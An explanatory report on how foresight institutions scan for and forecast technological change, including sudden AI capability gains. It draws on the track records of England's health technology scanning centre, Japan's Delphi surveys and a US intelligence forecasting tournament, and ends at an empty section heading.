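# Foresight institutions and sudden gains in AI capability: what they do and how well they have worked

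## What foresight institutions do and how their warnings can be scored

A foresight institution has the ongoing job of looking for future change and informing decision-makers. Governments, parliaments, intelligence services, international organisations and private research groups all run them. Some report weekly and others every five years. Artificial intelligence is a hard test for all of them because the abilities of AI models sometimes rise much faster than recent trends suggested, and a warning that arrives after the rise is of little use.

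### The kinds of work

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. *Horizon Scanning*, by the German innovation research institute Fraunhofer ISI, divides the method into scoping (deciding where to look), the scan itself, and sensemaking (judging which finds matter most). The UK Government Office for Science scans weekly. According to the OECD chapter *Tools for agility* (2025), the office's staff go through science journals, white papers, reports and selected social media, add what they hear from experts and at conferences, and look for patterns in that week's findings. Many of the signals scanners pick up come to nothing, because they look where there is still hardly any of the past data needed to extend a trend line.

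Other methods start from a definite question. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions in repeated rounds, seeing the group's earlier answers before they answer again. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy runs a long series of these surveys. In probability forecasting, forecasters estimate the probability of a precisely worded event. Metaculus, an online platform, collects such estimates and settles each question by criteria written in advance. A scenario exercise describes several contrasting futures, usually without probabilities, so that officials can test a plan against each one. The UK Government Office for Science has written a set of scenarios for AI, and *The futures of artificial intelligence* (Mehnert, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) presents three for European research and innovation.

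Two other kinds of work are specific to AI. Trend measurement tracks how the abilities of the best models change from one release to the next. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. Model testing checks a new model, sometimes before its release, for abilities that could be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, does this kind of testing.

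The older kinds of work are far more common, and there is a recent count of sorts. For Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*, researchers gathered 64 openly available technology scans from 2020 to 2025 and helped to sort the organisations behind such scans into types. Their results went into the OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), a guide for policymakers that draws on 129 exercises from the same years. The scanners run from single government units to international initiatives, and practice varies a great deal:

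- The German parliament's technology assessment office has scanned since 2014. According to TAB's *Current analyses from horizon scanning*, it has published 88 briefs of about ten pages each, for parliamentary groups and committees.
- For the European Commission, Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini (2025) ran text-mining software over scientific papers and patents and came out with 221 "weak signals" in twelve clusters, all from a single year.
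- Germany's research ministry keeps a dashboard of publications, patents, start-ups and venture capital for more than 90 technologies.
- Australian and New Zealand agencies have shared a scanning service and database since 2004, as the OECD's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021) records.

In its summary of the 129 exercises, the OECD highlights advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering, and mentions AI as a tool for scanning. That may be an accident of summarising, but the methods do seem to suit some technologies better than others. Software that mines peer-reviewed papers and patents is well suited to detecting a new battery chemistry, but probably poorly suited to detecting a jump in AI capability, because a new model may be on sale before any paper about it has been peer-reviewed.

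### Measuring a sudden gain

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which AI models are scored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. A saturated benchmark cannot show a jump in capability, because the best scores are already close to the maximum.

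A sudden capability gain is a rise in what AI can do that is large compared with what the earlier trend implied for that date. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by a group that studies the future of AI, sets out a simple way to express its size in years:

jump in years = (score reached − score the trend implied) ÷ (points gained per year)

Suppose the best score on a test has been rising 10 points a year and stood at 100 last January. On that trend, it would reach 110 this January. If a new model scores 135 instead, it is 25 points above trend, a sudden gain equal to 2.5 years of progress at the earlier rate.

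The hard part of this method is choosing the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) applied it to 38 historical trends, from bridge spans to explosives. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially, but 11 to 13 years ahead if growth followed a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster. The choice of measure matters as much. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* treats Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview as a leap of roughly the size in its title. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports outside estimates that put the same model on trend on Epoch AI's index, but adds that Anthropic's own version of the index makes this less clear.

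Of the 38 trends, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained a jump of a century or more. AI Impacts had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so these figures are roughly an upper bound on how common jumps are in technology generally. The two AI cases showed no jump of ten years or more. They were the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, the image-recognition system that won a well-known competition in 2012. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the AlexNet comparison rests on only two earlier years of competition data, and ten years is a very high threshold in a field where a one-year jump could upset most government plans.

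### Three different things that look sudden

The plainest case is a break in the trend, where progress actually speeds up or jumps relative to its own past. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found such a break on three of the four measures it examined, where models trained to reason at length before answering brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, so the break may not extend far beyond those fields.

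A one-off leap in capability is visible as soon as someone tests the model, but a change of pace takes longer to detect because the first fast months look like noise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that, in simulated data, a method that merges many benchmarks into one scale detected a doubling of the pace about three months after it began. Real data are messier, so detection would probably take longer. Measuring trends can confirm a change of pace only after it has begun. Advance warning would have to come from watching for its causes, such as a new way of training models.

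A steady trend can also cross a threshold of usefulness. In a job of 50 steps where one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds about 8% of the time. At 97% per step it succeeds 22% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. Small, steady gains in reliability per step can therefore make a model useful for a job it used to fail almost every time. Researchers still dispute how many of the AI abilities that seemed to appear abruptly arose this way. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) leaves that dispute open and concludes that the underlying trend is steady enough for institutions to plan around. This conclusion is fair for threshold crossings, if planners know which threshold matters and roughly where it lies, but it doesn't help them prepare for a break in the trend itself.

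Finally, a single release can reveal private progress, because companies have models that the public has not seen. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the period covered by its *Progress Report* (2026), March to June. Suppose a company's private models gain 10 points a year, matching the public trend, and it releases nothing for two years. Its next release scores 20 points higher and looks dramatic, but the jump is zero by the formula above because two years of progress took two years. The release lands above the trend only if private progress was faster than the public trend. Either way, some people knew about the gains beforehand, and whether a government gets a warning depends more on access than on forecasting skill. Sarma and colleagues consider the extent to which AI is already automating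 AI research the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains. They argue that companies can track this from inside, and that outsiders who infer it from indirect signs will do much worse.

### Scoring a warning

Meteorologists have worked out most of the vocabulary for this. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather scientists, uses an invented year of daily rain forecasts:

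| | It rained | It stayed dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 days | 38 days |
| No rain forecast | 23 days | 222 days |

The forecasters predicted rain on 82 of the 105 days when it rained, a hit rate of 78%. They predicted rain 120 times and were wrong 38 times, a false alarm share of 32%. For a foresight institution, the hit rate is the share of developments that proved important that it had flagged in advance, and the false alarm share is the share of flagged developments that proved unimportant. Neither measure means much alone, because an institution can raise its hit rate by flagging more developments.

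The bottom right cell cannot be filled in for technology scanning, because nobody can count the developments that a scanner rightly ignored. Overall accuracy and the "false alarm rate" both depend on that count, so neither can be used. The National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* distinguishes the false alarm rate from the false alarm share, which it calls the "false alarm ratio". The rate divides false alarms by all the dry days, while the share divides them by the forecasts of rain. The hit rate requires a list of developments that proved important, which someone other than the scanner should draw up.

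Probability forecasts need a different score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance always scores 0.25.

One bad score is weak evidence that a forecaster is poor. If 20% was the right probability, the event still happens one time in five, and over many such questions the forecaster's score averages 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Judging a forecaster fairly therefore takes many resolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting about advanced AI. Forecasts of rare events are even harder to judge. If an event has a 5% chance each year, a forecaster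 who always says 0% averages 0.05, and one who always says 5% averages 0.0475. The scores are almost the same, though only the 5% forecast gives anyone a reason to prepare.

Lead time is the time between a warning reaching someone able to act and the event it warned of. If a research group publishes a warning in March, a minister reads it in September and the model comes out in December, the lead time is three months, counted from September. The National Weather Service averages lead time over hits only, so an institution scored this way could miss nearly everything and still report a long average lead time.

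All these measures concern accuracy or timing, so a warning can score well on them and still be useless. The Joint Working Group's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. A warning can also score badly and be useful. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L. Without it, the expected loss is the probability p times L, so the precaution is worth taking whenever p is greater than C/L. If it costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, a 20% warning is enough to justify acting. If the event then happens, the precaution has prevented a loss ten times its cost, even though the forecast receives a poor score of 0.64. By the same logic, the working group accepts deliberate over-warning where a miss is very costly, as with fog at airports.

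Almost none of these scoring methods work for scenarios. Scenario writers usually say they are not making predictions, and a Brier score can't be calculated without a probability. A set of contrasting futures covers so much ground that one of them will probably resemble what happens. But each scenario combines many details, so none will come true exactly as written, and a grader has to decide how much resemblance counts. An outsider can check whether events stayed within the range of the set and whether any plan changed because of it. There is little evidence on whether plans changed. *Foresight State of Play*, a review written for an exchange among European governments, acknowledges that what is known about the impact of foresight comes from self-assessment and qualitative review. Cuhls, van der Giessen and Toivanen (2015) say in *Models of Horizon Scanning* that they chose their cases because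 people regarded them as successes.

### From noticing to acting

A useful warning has to get through four steps, and it can fail at any of them. First, someone must notice the development, which is measured by hit rate and false alarm share. Second, someone must estimate how large it will be and how soon it will come, preferably with a probability that others can score later. Third, someone must deliver that estimate to a person with the power to act, and lead time is counted from that moment. Fourth, that person must act. No standard score exists for this last step, so evaluators can only look at what was decided and ask whether the warning influenced the decision.

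It is easy to underrate how much the delivery of a warning matters. Cuhls and colleagues found that bare data and machine-generated results often go unused because recipients struggle to interpret them. They advised the European Commission to set up a brokering function between scanners and users, and to time results to the policy calendar. If a correct report arrives a month after an annual budget closes, it must in practice wait eleven months for the next one, which shortens its useful lead time by the same amount.

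Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues think this is part of why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts. They suggest asking conditional questions (how would the outlook change under this investment, or that agreement?) and deciding in advance which observations would require a plan to be reconsidered. One of their examples of such an observation is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own.

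## English health technology scanning and Japan's Delphi surveys

Researchers have rarely checked a foresight institution's predictions years later, but they have done so for England's scanning centre for new medical technology and Japan's national survey of technology experts. The English staff look two or three years ahead, mostly at products that companies are already testing, while the Japanese experts look thirty years ahead, often at things nobody has built yet.

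### How the English centre works

The National Horizon Scanning Centre, at the University of Birmingham, gave the National Health Service (NHS) early notice of new medical technologies. It later became the Horizon Scanning Research and Intelligence Centre, and the Innovation Observatory now does this work.

Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, describe how the centre tracked drugs in development. Staff asked drug companies what they were developing and when they expected to apply for and receive a licence. They also searched scientific publications, the trade and general press, commercial research databases and UK PharmaScan, a database of medicines in development. They then picked out the products likely to have a significant impact on patients or the NHS within two to three years. They aimed to report on a new drug about 20 months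 before launch, and on a new use for an existing drug about 15 months before.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which appraises treatments for the NHS, used the reports to choose which products to appraise and when. The warnings therefore reached an organization that could act on them, unlike those in many foresight reports.

How scanners pick out the important products is harder to describe, because they seldom publish their exact methods. Spain's RedETS programme, which scans for health technologies other than drugs, is fairly open about its process. According to Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, a working group and clinicians screen the technologies found, and staff then rank those that remain with a prioritisation tool called PriTec. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026) notes that the field still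 has no standard guidance on how to report identification, selection and prioritisation. Without such guidance, two centres can quote the same accuracy figure for quite different tasks.

### What the 71% is a share of

The best-known check of the English centre is by Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*. They treated each prediction of impact like a diagnostic test result and compared it with what experts thought of the technology's impact three to five years later. They reported four percentages, and each is a share of a different group:

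- Sensitivity was 71%. Of the technologies that experts later judged important, the centre had predicted that 71% would be. This is the hit rate.
- Specificity was 73%. Of the technologies that experts later judged unimportant, the centre had predicted as much for 73%.
- The positive predictive value was 14%. Of the technologies that the centre had predicted would be important, 14% proved so, which makes the false alarm share 86%.
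- The negative predictive value was 98%. Of the technologies that the centre had predicted would be unimportant, 98% were.

A hit rate of 71% and a false alarm share of 86% sound like results from two different institutions. They fit together because very few of the technologies turned out to matter. The four percentages are consistent with each other only if about 6% of the technologies proved important. Here is what that looks like for 100 technologies, rounded to whole numbers:

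| | Proved important | Proved unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre predicted an impact | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| Centre predicted little impact | 2 | 69 | 71 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

An official who reads only about the 29 flagged technologies skips 71 others and still sees four of the six that matter. That's a decent result if reading a report takes little effort, but a poor one if each flag sets off an expensive preparation, since 25 of the 29 preparations will be wasted. A flagged technology has about a 14% chance of proving important, so by the cost and loss rule, preparing for it is worthwhile only if the preparation costs less than about a seventh of the loss it would prevent.

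The table also shows why overall accuracy is a bad measure here. The centre was right about 73 of the 100 technologies, while a scanner who never flagged anything would be right about 94 but useless, because they would miss all six that should have been flagged.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the 71% figure, and one is the small sample. Simpson and colleagues give a very wide 95% confidence interval, from 36% to 92%. Their summary doesn't include raw counts, but five hits out of seven would produce exactly that percentage and, by a standard formula, exactly that interval. So the best-known accuracy figure in health technology scanning is probably based on about seven important technologies. If one of the hits had been a miss, the figure would have been 57%.

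Another problem is that the table leaves out technologies the centre's staff never came across. Simpson and colleagues could calculate a specificity only because they scored a closed list, the technologies on which the centre had made a prediction. The 71% therefore seems to measure how well the staff judged the importance of what they had found. It doesn't measure how much they failed to find, which may matter more for sudden gains in AI.

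The outcome was also a matter of opinion, because experts decided after three to five years whether a technology had made an impact. Simpson and colleagues call this an imperfect standard that may bias the results. They also point out that a useful warning can be counted as a false alarm, because the main purpose of an early warning system is to help a health service control which technologies spread. If a warning leads the NHS to restrict a costly device of little benefit, for example, the device has little impact. Some of the 25 false alarms in the table could be of this kind, but the published figures don't show how many.

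A later review of the centre's record, *Analysing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity in the United Kingdom* (Packer and colleagues, 2012), reported good sensitivity and a "false positive rate" of 60%. The 60% could be a share of the flagged technologies, which would be a big improvement on the 86% of 2004, or a share of the unimportant technologies, which would be much worse than the earlier 27%. In the table of 100, with the same four hits, the centre would flag 10 technologies under the first reading and 60 under the second. The first reading is more plausible because a centre can fairly easily count the false alarms among its own reports.

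### How well companies know their own dates

A health service also needs to know when a product will arrive. Doos and colleagues looked at 194 new drugs and new uses of existing drugs that European regulators licensed between 2009 and 2013. For 123 of them, the centre had the company's predicted date for applying for the licence, receiving it, or both. The study counted a prediction as accurate if it was within one month of the real date. Companies got 44% of their application dates and 24% of their licensing dates right. The centre had both dates for 80 drugs, and companies got both right for only nine of them.

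These figures measure the accuracy of the companies' dates, which the centre was passing on. They don't show whether the centre chose the right drugs, but they do show how uncertain timing is even for the people running the project. The gap between 44% and 24% makes sense because a company at least partly controls when it applies for a licence, while the regulator decides when to grant it.

Companies' predictions were somewhat more accurate in the last two years before licensing. Of the 63 predictions they made in that period, 17 (27%) were accurate, compared with nine of the 45 (20%) they made earlier. The paper's abstract makes the improvement look much larger because it mistakenly gives almost two-thirds as the share of predictions from those two years that were accurate. That figure is the share of all 26 accurate predictions that companies made in those two years.

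The errors were mostly harmless, because companies tended to be optimistic about when a new drug would be licensed. When they predicted too early a date, the licence came an average of about ten months after it. An official who had 20 months' notice and prepared on time would then have extra months to spare, whereas a licence that came ten months early would halve the notice. Drug licensing dates usually move only when something goes wrong, which delays them. There's no general reason to expect the same of technologies that don't have to go through trials and a regulator.

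Agencies in Spain and Singapore have started similar checks on technologies other than drugs, whose route to market is less fixed. Puñal-Riobóo and colleagues set out to measure how accurately the Spanish programme had identified disruptive technologies between 2016 and 2023, using its own files and later full assessments. In Singapore, staff identified 1,703 medical technologies between 2020 and 2023. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, compared those that had gone through in-depth assessment with ten trends named by a Canadian health technology agency, and collected feedback from clinicians and policymakers. The feedback concerns usefulness, which the English studies hardly cover. But comparing the two agencies' lists only measures how far they agree, and agencies that read the same journals and talk to the same manufacturers can agree while missing the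 same technologies.

### How Japan's surveys work

Japan has surveyed its technology experts about every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the surveys since the fifth, published in 1992. The number of topics has varied, from 644 in the first survey to 1,149 in the fifth.

For the eleventh survey, in 2019, seven panels with a total of 74 members wrote 702 topics, each a short statement of something that might be achieved by 2050. According to NISTEP, 6,697 experts answered in the first round. They rated each topic's importance to Japan and the country's competitiveness in it, chose the period in which they expected it to become technically possible somewhere in the world, and picked policies that would help achieve it. In the second round, 5,352 of them answered again. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the twelfth survey followed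 the same pattern in the summer of 2024, with 836 topics and 4,761 experts.

Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that repeating the questions in a second round brought opinions closer together, especially about dates. For around a fifth of the topics, the second round put the expected date two or three years later. This agreement isn't evidence of accuracy, because some respondents move towards the majority once they have seen it, and the experts with the most unusual views have the furthest to move.

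### What happened to Japan's topics

NISTEP's checks are probably the longest record of this kind. Expert panels judge whether each old topic has been realised fully, partly or not at all. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had been fully or partly realised by the end of 2009. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covers 1,596 topics from the 1990s surveys and also reports about 70%. The 1,596 topics include 147 carried over from the fifth survey because an earlier check had found them unrealised, so this isn't a fresh sample.

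Japan's 70% and England's 71% measure nearly opposite things. The English figure is the share of important technologies that the centre flagged, while the Japanese figure is the share of listed topics that came true. The closest English counterpart to the Japanese figure is the 14%, which is a stricter test because a topic can come true without turning out to be important. Japan has no hit rate. Calculating one would require listing the technologies that mattered most after 1971 and then looking for them in the old surveys. Yokoo acknowledges that the surveys may have missed important technologies.

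The 70% also depends heavily on partial successes. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the position roughly twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
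| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall from 28% to 10% is weak evidence that the experts got worse at forecasting, because the questions changed between surveys. Experts had expected about 24% of the topics in the first survey to come true fairly soon, compared with less than 2% in the fifth. The panels also wrote more topics about technologies coming into widespread use, which are hard to grade with a yes or no.

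The institute's "partly realised" category is generous. A topic can qualify if some of its parts came true, or if its wording was vague but something like it happened to some extent. One topic from 1992 was the development of artificial intelligence that mimics the thought process in the brain, which experts expected in 2017. In 2009, three years before AlexNet, a panel judged it partly realised, which would probably have surprised most AI researchers.

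The grading could be harsh as well. One topic from 1987 was the widespread use of electronic newspapers delivered by satellite or ground broadcasting, which experts expected in 2001. The panel marked it unrealised for lack of need. By then millions of people read newspapers on the internet, so the experts had correctly predicted the need but not the technology that would meet it. The panels explained around 30% of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys by saying that another technology had served the purpose instead.

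### Errors in timing

The panels that checked the first five Japanese surveys did not work out how many years off a typical forecast was. Yokoo explains that they did not compare predicted and actual years because the exact year in which something was realised is often difficult to pin down. The available evidence is a set of individual cases, which show large errors in both directions.

The forecast dates for some achievements kept moving later. In more than thirty years of surveys, a practical way to stop cancer cells spreading through the body stayed about fifteen years away. In 1977 experts expected it by 1993. In 1992 they expected it by 2007 or 2011, depending on which panel's version of the question they answered. In the ninth survey, they expected the method itself by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032.

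Panels that checked each survey about twenty years later found that 20% to 30% of the topics forecast for a still later date had already come true, at least in part. Most of these topics seem to be in biology and medicine. In 1992, experts forecast that 46 life science topics would be realised after 2010, but panels judged 29 of them wholly or partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early. Yokoo suggests that experts assume too readily that a distant and difficult goal must take a long time.

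The cloning of Dolly the sheep is the clearest case of a sudden gain. In the sixth survey, experts gave 2015 as the date for cloning livestock from an ordinary body cell. Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly in February 1997, just after the experts had filled in the questionnaire, so the forecast was 18 years out. Yokoo attributes the error to the method, because a Delphi survey reports the median answer and the few people who see a breakthrough coming are by definition far from the median. That is surely part of the explanation, but secrecy may have mattered as much. Dolly was born in July 1996, and her makers kept quiet until they could publish. Some of the experts may therefore have been giving a date nearly twenty years away for something that already existed, an error that no way of combining their answers would have corrected.

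Studies of other technology forecasts suggest that Japan's pattern is normal. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) graded forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Accuracy differed greatly between forecasts about information technology and those about weapons and other physical systems. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), which covered forecasts from many sources, found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. Predicted dates were about as likely to be too early as too late.

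Thoughtful people can disagree about the value of expert surveys largely because some need to know whether a development will happen and others need to know when. A government deciding which fields to fund for twenty years can use a list on which 70% of the entries come true in some form, even if many of the dates are wrong. The same list is of little use to a government that wants to know whether next year's AI models will be able to break into its networks.

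### What the Japanese surveys had to say about AI

Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Changes in science and technology forecasts found by searching the Delphi surveys for generative AI and artificial intelligence*, searched about 10,000 topics from all twelve surveys for the Japanese term for artificial intelligence and the abbreviation "AI". They found 122, all from 1987 or later:

| Survey | Topics naming AI |
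|---|---|
| 1987 | 13 |
| 1992 | 14 |
| 1997 | 10 |
| 2001 | 5 |
| 2005 | 1 |
| 2010 | 0 |
| 2015 | 6 |
| 2019 | 29 |
| 2025 | 44 |

The number of topics that mentioned AI by name fell to zero in the 2010 survey, two years before AlexNet and the deep learning boom. Kishimoto and Tomizawa connect the counts with successive booms in AI and point out that panels draft their topics a few years before a survey appears. The panels seem to have written about AI when it was already fashionable and dropped it when it was not, so the counts are a delayed record of expert attention. A keyword search misses topics on speech recognition or translation that don't use the term, so the zero probably overstates the neglect.

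The topics themselves deserve more credit. In the 1980s and 1990s, panels asked about artificial brains made of chips joined to living cells, which led to little, but also about a workstation that could stand in for a secretary. In 2015 they asked about AI that could understand and join a conversation, and AI that could teach foreign languages. In 2019 they asked about AI that could draft legal documents. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so readers of the 2015 and 2019 surveys would have seen some of its main uses described three to seven years in advance. They could not have told from the surveys that so many of these uses would arrive together in one product.

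The 2025 survey includes topics on general-purpose AI that outperforms specialists, AI that forms a hypothesis and tests it by experiment, and measures for dealing with AI that has surpassed humans. Experts scored the importance of these topics at 72 to 79, just under the 80 that Kishimoto and Tomizawa treat as high. They gave 86 to a topic on using AI to create jobs and halve working hours. According to the science journalist Koiwai (2026), the five topics that experts rated most important overall were about recycling in battery production, urban flooding, failing river banks, intrusion into control systems and connected devices, and weather forecasting. These are sensible priorities for Japan, but a minister who read only the top of the list would not have concluded that AI needed urgent attention.

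### Why drugs are easier to see coming

The English centre's staff have an easier task than the Japanese experts and are not obviously better forecasters. Their task is easier mainly because a new drug can be tracked for years before any patient can get it on prescription. Companies list their clinical trials in public registers, and by the middle stage of testing most are discussing a likely licensing date. They then have to apply to a regulator, and the law limits how long the European Medicines Agency may take to review an application. Staff who miss a drug at one stage have another chance to spot it at the next.

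Frontier models have no equivalent trail. No public register lists the models that companies are training, and no regulator like the European Medicines Agency decides when one may go on sale. Outsiders can see physical signs such as new data centres and large chip orders. These give a rough idea of how much computing power a company will have, but they are a much weaker guide to what its next model will be able to do, especially when progress comes from a new training method that needs no new data centre.

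Forecasters would also have less time to assess AI models than new drugs. The English centre's normal lead time for a new drug is 20 months, and a leading AI company may release several models in that period. Even an organisation that copied the centre's procedure perfectly would spend much of its time describing models that had already come out.

A more basic difference is that people know what a drug is for. By the time the centre reports on a drug, it has a target disease, a dose and results from earlier trials, though it is still uncertain how well the drug works, when it will arrive and how widely doctors will use it. A company training a frontier model can predict its average score on some tests, but it discovers many specific abilities only by testing the finished model, and users find more after release. The closest equivalent in medicine is a new use for an old drug. The drug company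 has to go back to the regulator before it can market the new use, which gives the scanner another warning, whereas an AI company doesn't have to apply for permission when its chatbot turns out to be good at finding security flaws.

Some of the conditions that helped the English centre work could be recreated for AI. Companies told the centre their expected dates because they wanted the NHS to be ready to buy, and the centre kept the details confidential. AI companies have more to fear from leaks to rivals and less to gain from a government being ready, but some have given METR access to internal models on agreed terms, and governments have arranged their own access. Release dates should be relatively easy to predict, because an AI company controls them almost entirely, and drug companies were better at predicting the step they partly controlled than the step the regulator controlled.

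A confidential register of this kind, with each model's expected release date and computing power, would give officials a list of upcoming models to prepare for. After a few years, an evaluator could also score the register by comparing its entries with outcomes, as Doos and colleagues did for drugs. The column for what each model will be able to do would stay mostly empty until training was well advanced, because the company itself wouldn't know before then.

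## Forecasting and foresight units in US intelligence

US intelligence agencies funded forecasting experiments throughout the 2010s. The experiments went well as research, but very few of the forecasts reached a finished intelligence report. The agencies did not find a customer that needed the forecasts to plan its own work, as NICE needed the reports from England's scanning centre.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 US intelligence organisations. The National Intelligence Council, part of ODNI, writes assessments on behalf of all 18. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research that these organisations might later use.

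### The forecasting tournament

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran a tournament in which research teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which involved five university-based teams and 199 questions. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters could change their answers as often as they liked.

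The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and randomly assigned them to different ways of working to test which ones helped.

Some volunteers took a 45-minute course that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that this kind of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% across the four years. Other volunteers worked in online teams, where they shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, about 2% of the total, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their scores didn't slip in the second year, which suggests that their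 first-year results weren't just luck.

The last component was an algorithm that averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with good records, and then moved the average towards 0% or 100%. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If several forecasters each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would probably be more confident than any of them. One common way to make the adjustment is to square the odds, which turns 70% into about 84%. The size of the adjustment has to be estimated from past questions.

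The second-year scores below are for individual forecasters, before any averaging. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are halved to match the usual 0-to-1 scale.

| Second-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Trained, working alone | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
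| Trained, in teams | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

In the first week of a question, untrained people working alone did little better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Superforecasters were as accurate in the first week as the untrained people were in the last, which amounts to about three months of extra notice on a question of average length. Participants chose which questions to answer, so some of the gap may exist because superforecasters chose easier ones, but they still led by a wide margin after the researchers corrected for this.

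These are impressive results for a narrow task. Someone had already chosen the questions, and nearly all of them were resolved within months. A tournament cannot provide warning of a development that nobody has written a question about. Skill at forecasting geopolitics also does not necessarily carry over to AI, where superforecasters later underestimated progress on several benchmarks.

### The claim about secret information

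The tournament's data don't quite support the best-known claim about it, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported a version of the claim in November 2013, and others, including some of the project's own researchers, have repeated it ever since.

The analysts' forecasts in the comparison came from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. A share that pays $1 and trades at 60 cents implies a 60% chance. This market used points instead of money.

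According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. An improvement of that size would lower a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.13. But the method combined ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, and nobody compared superforecasters alone with the analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler also point out that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius published his column.

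The method of combining forecasts seems to have mattered more than who made them. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reports that the project also ran a prediction market with its own volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. The researchers had picked the winning method after seeing the results, though they replied that several other methods came within 2% of it.

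So the agencies could probably have achieved much of the gain by asking their own analysts for probabilities and combining them better. The comparison is weak evidence about the value of secret information, because analysts using the classified market may have been forecasting outside their specialties. A commenter under the review gave the example of a Horn of Africa specialist forecasting the price of the rouble.

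The claim that the classified market beat the agencies' ordinary reports has a similar problem. Researchers took 99 questions from 41 reports and asked five experienced analysts what probability each report implied. The market's forecasts were about 11 percentage points closer to the truth on average than these implied probabilities. However, the analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, and analysts who forecast well themselves also extracted better forecasts from the reports, so the result may reflect the analysts' skill more than the quality of the reports.

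Analysts sometimes took very different probabilities from the same report, a less noticed result that seems more important. At least two analysts read the report behind 83 of the questions, and for 22 of these their probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more, so two officials could read the same careful report and come away with opposite expectations.

### Questions about science and technology

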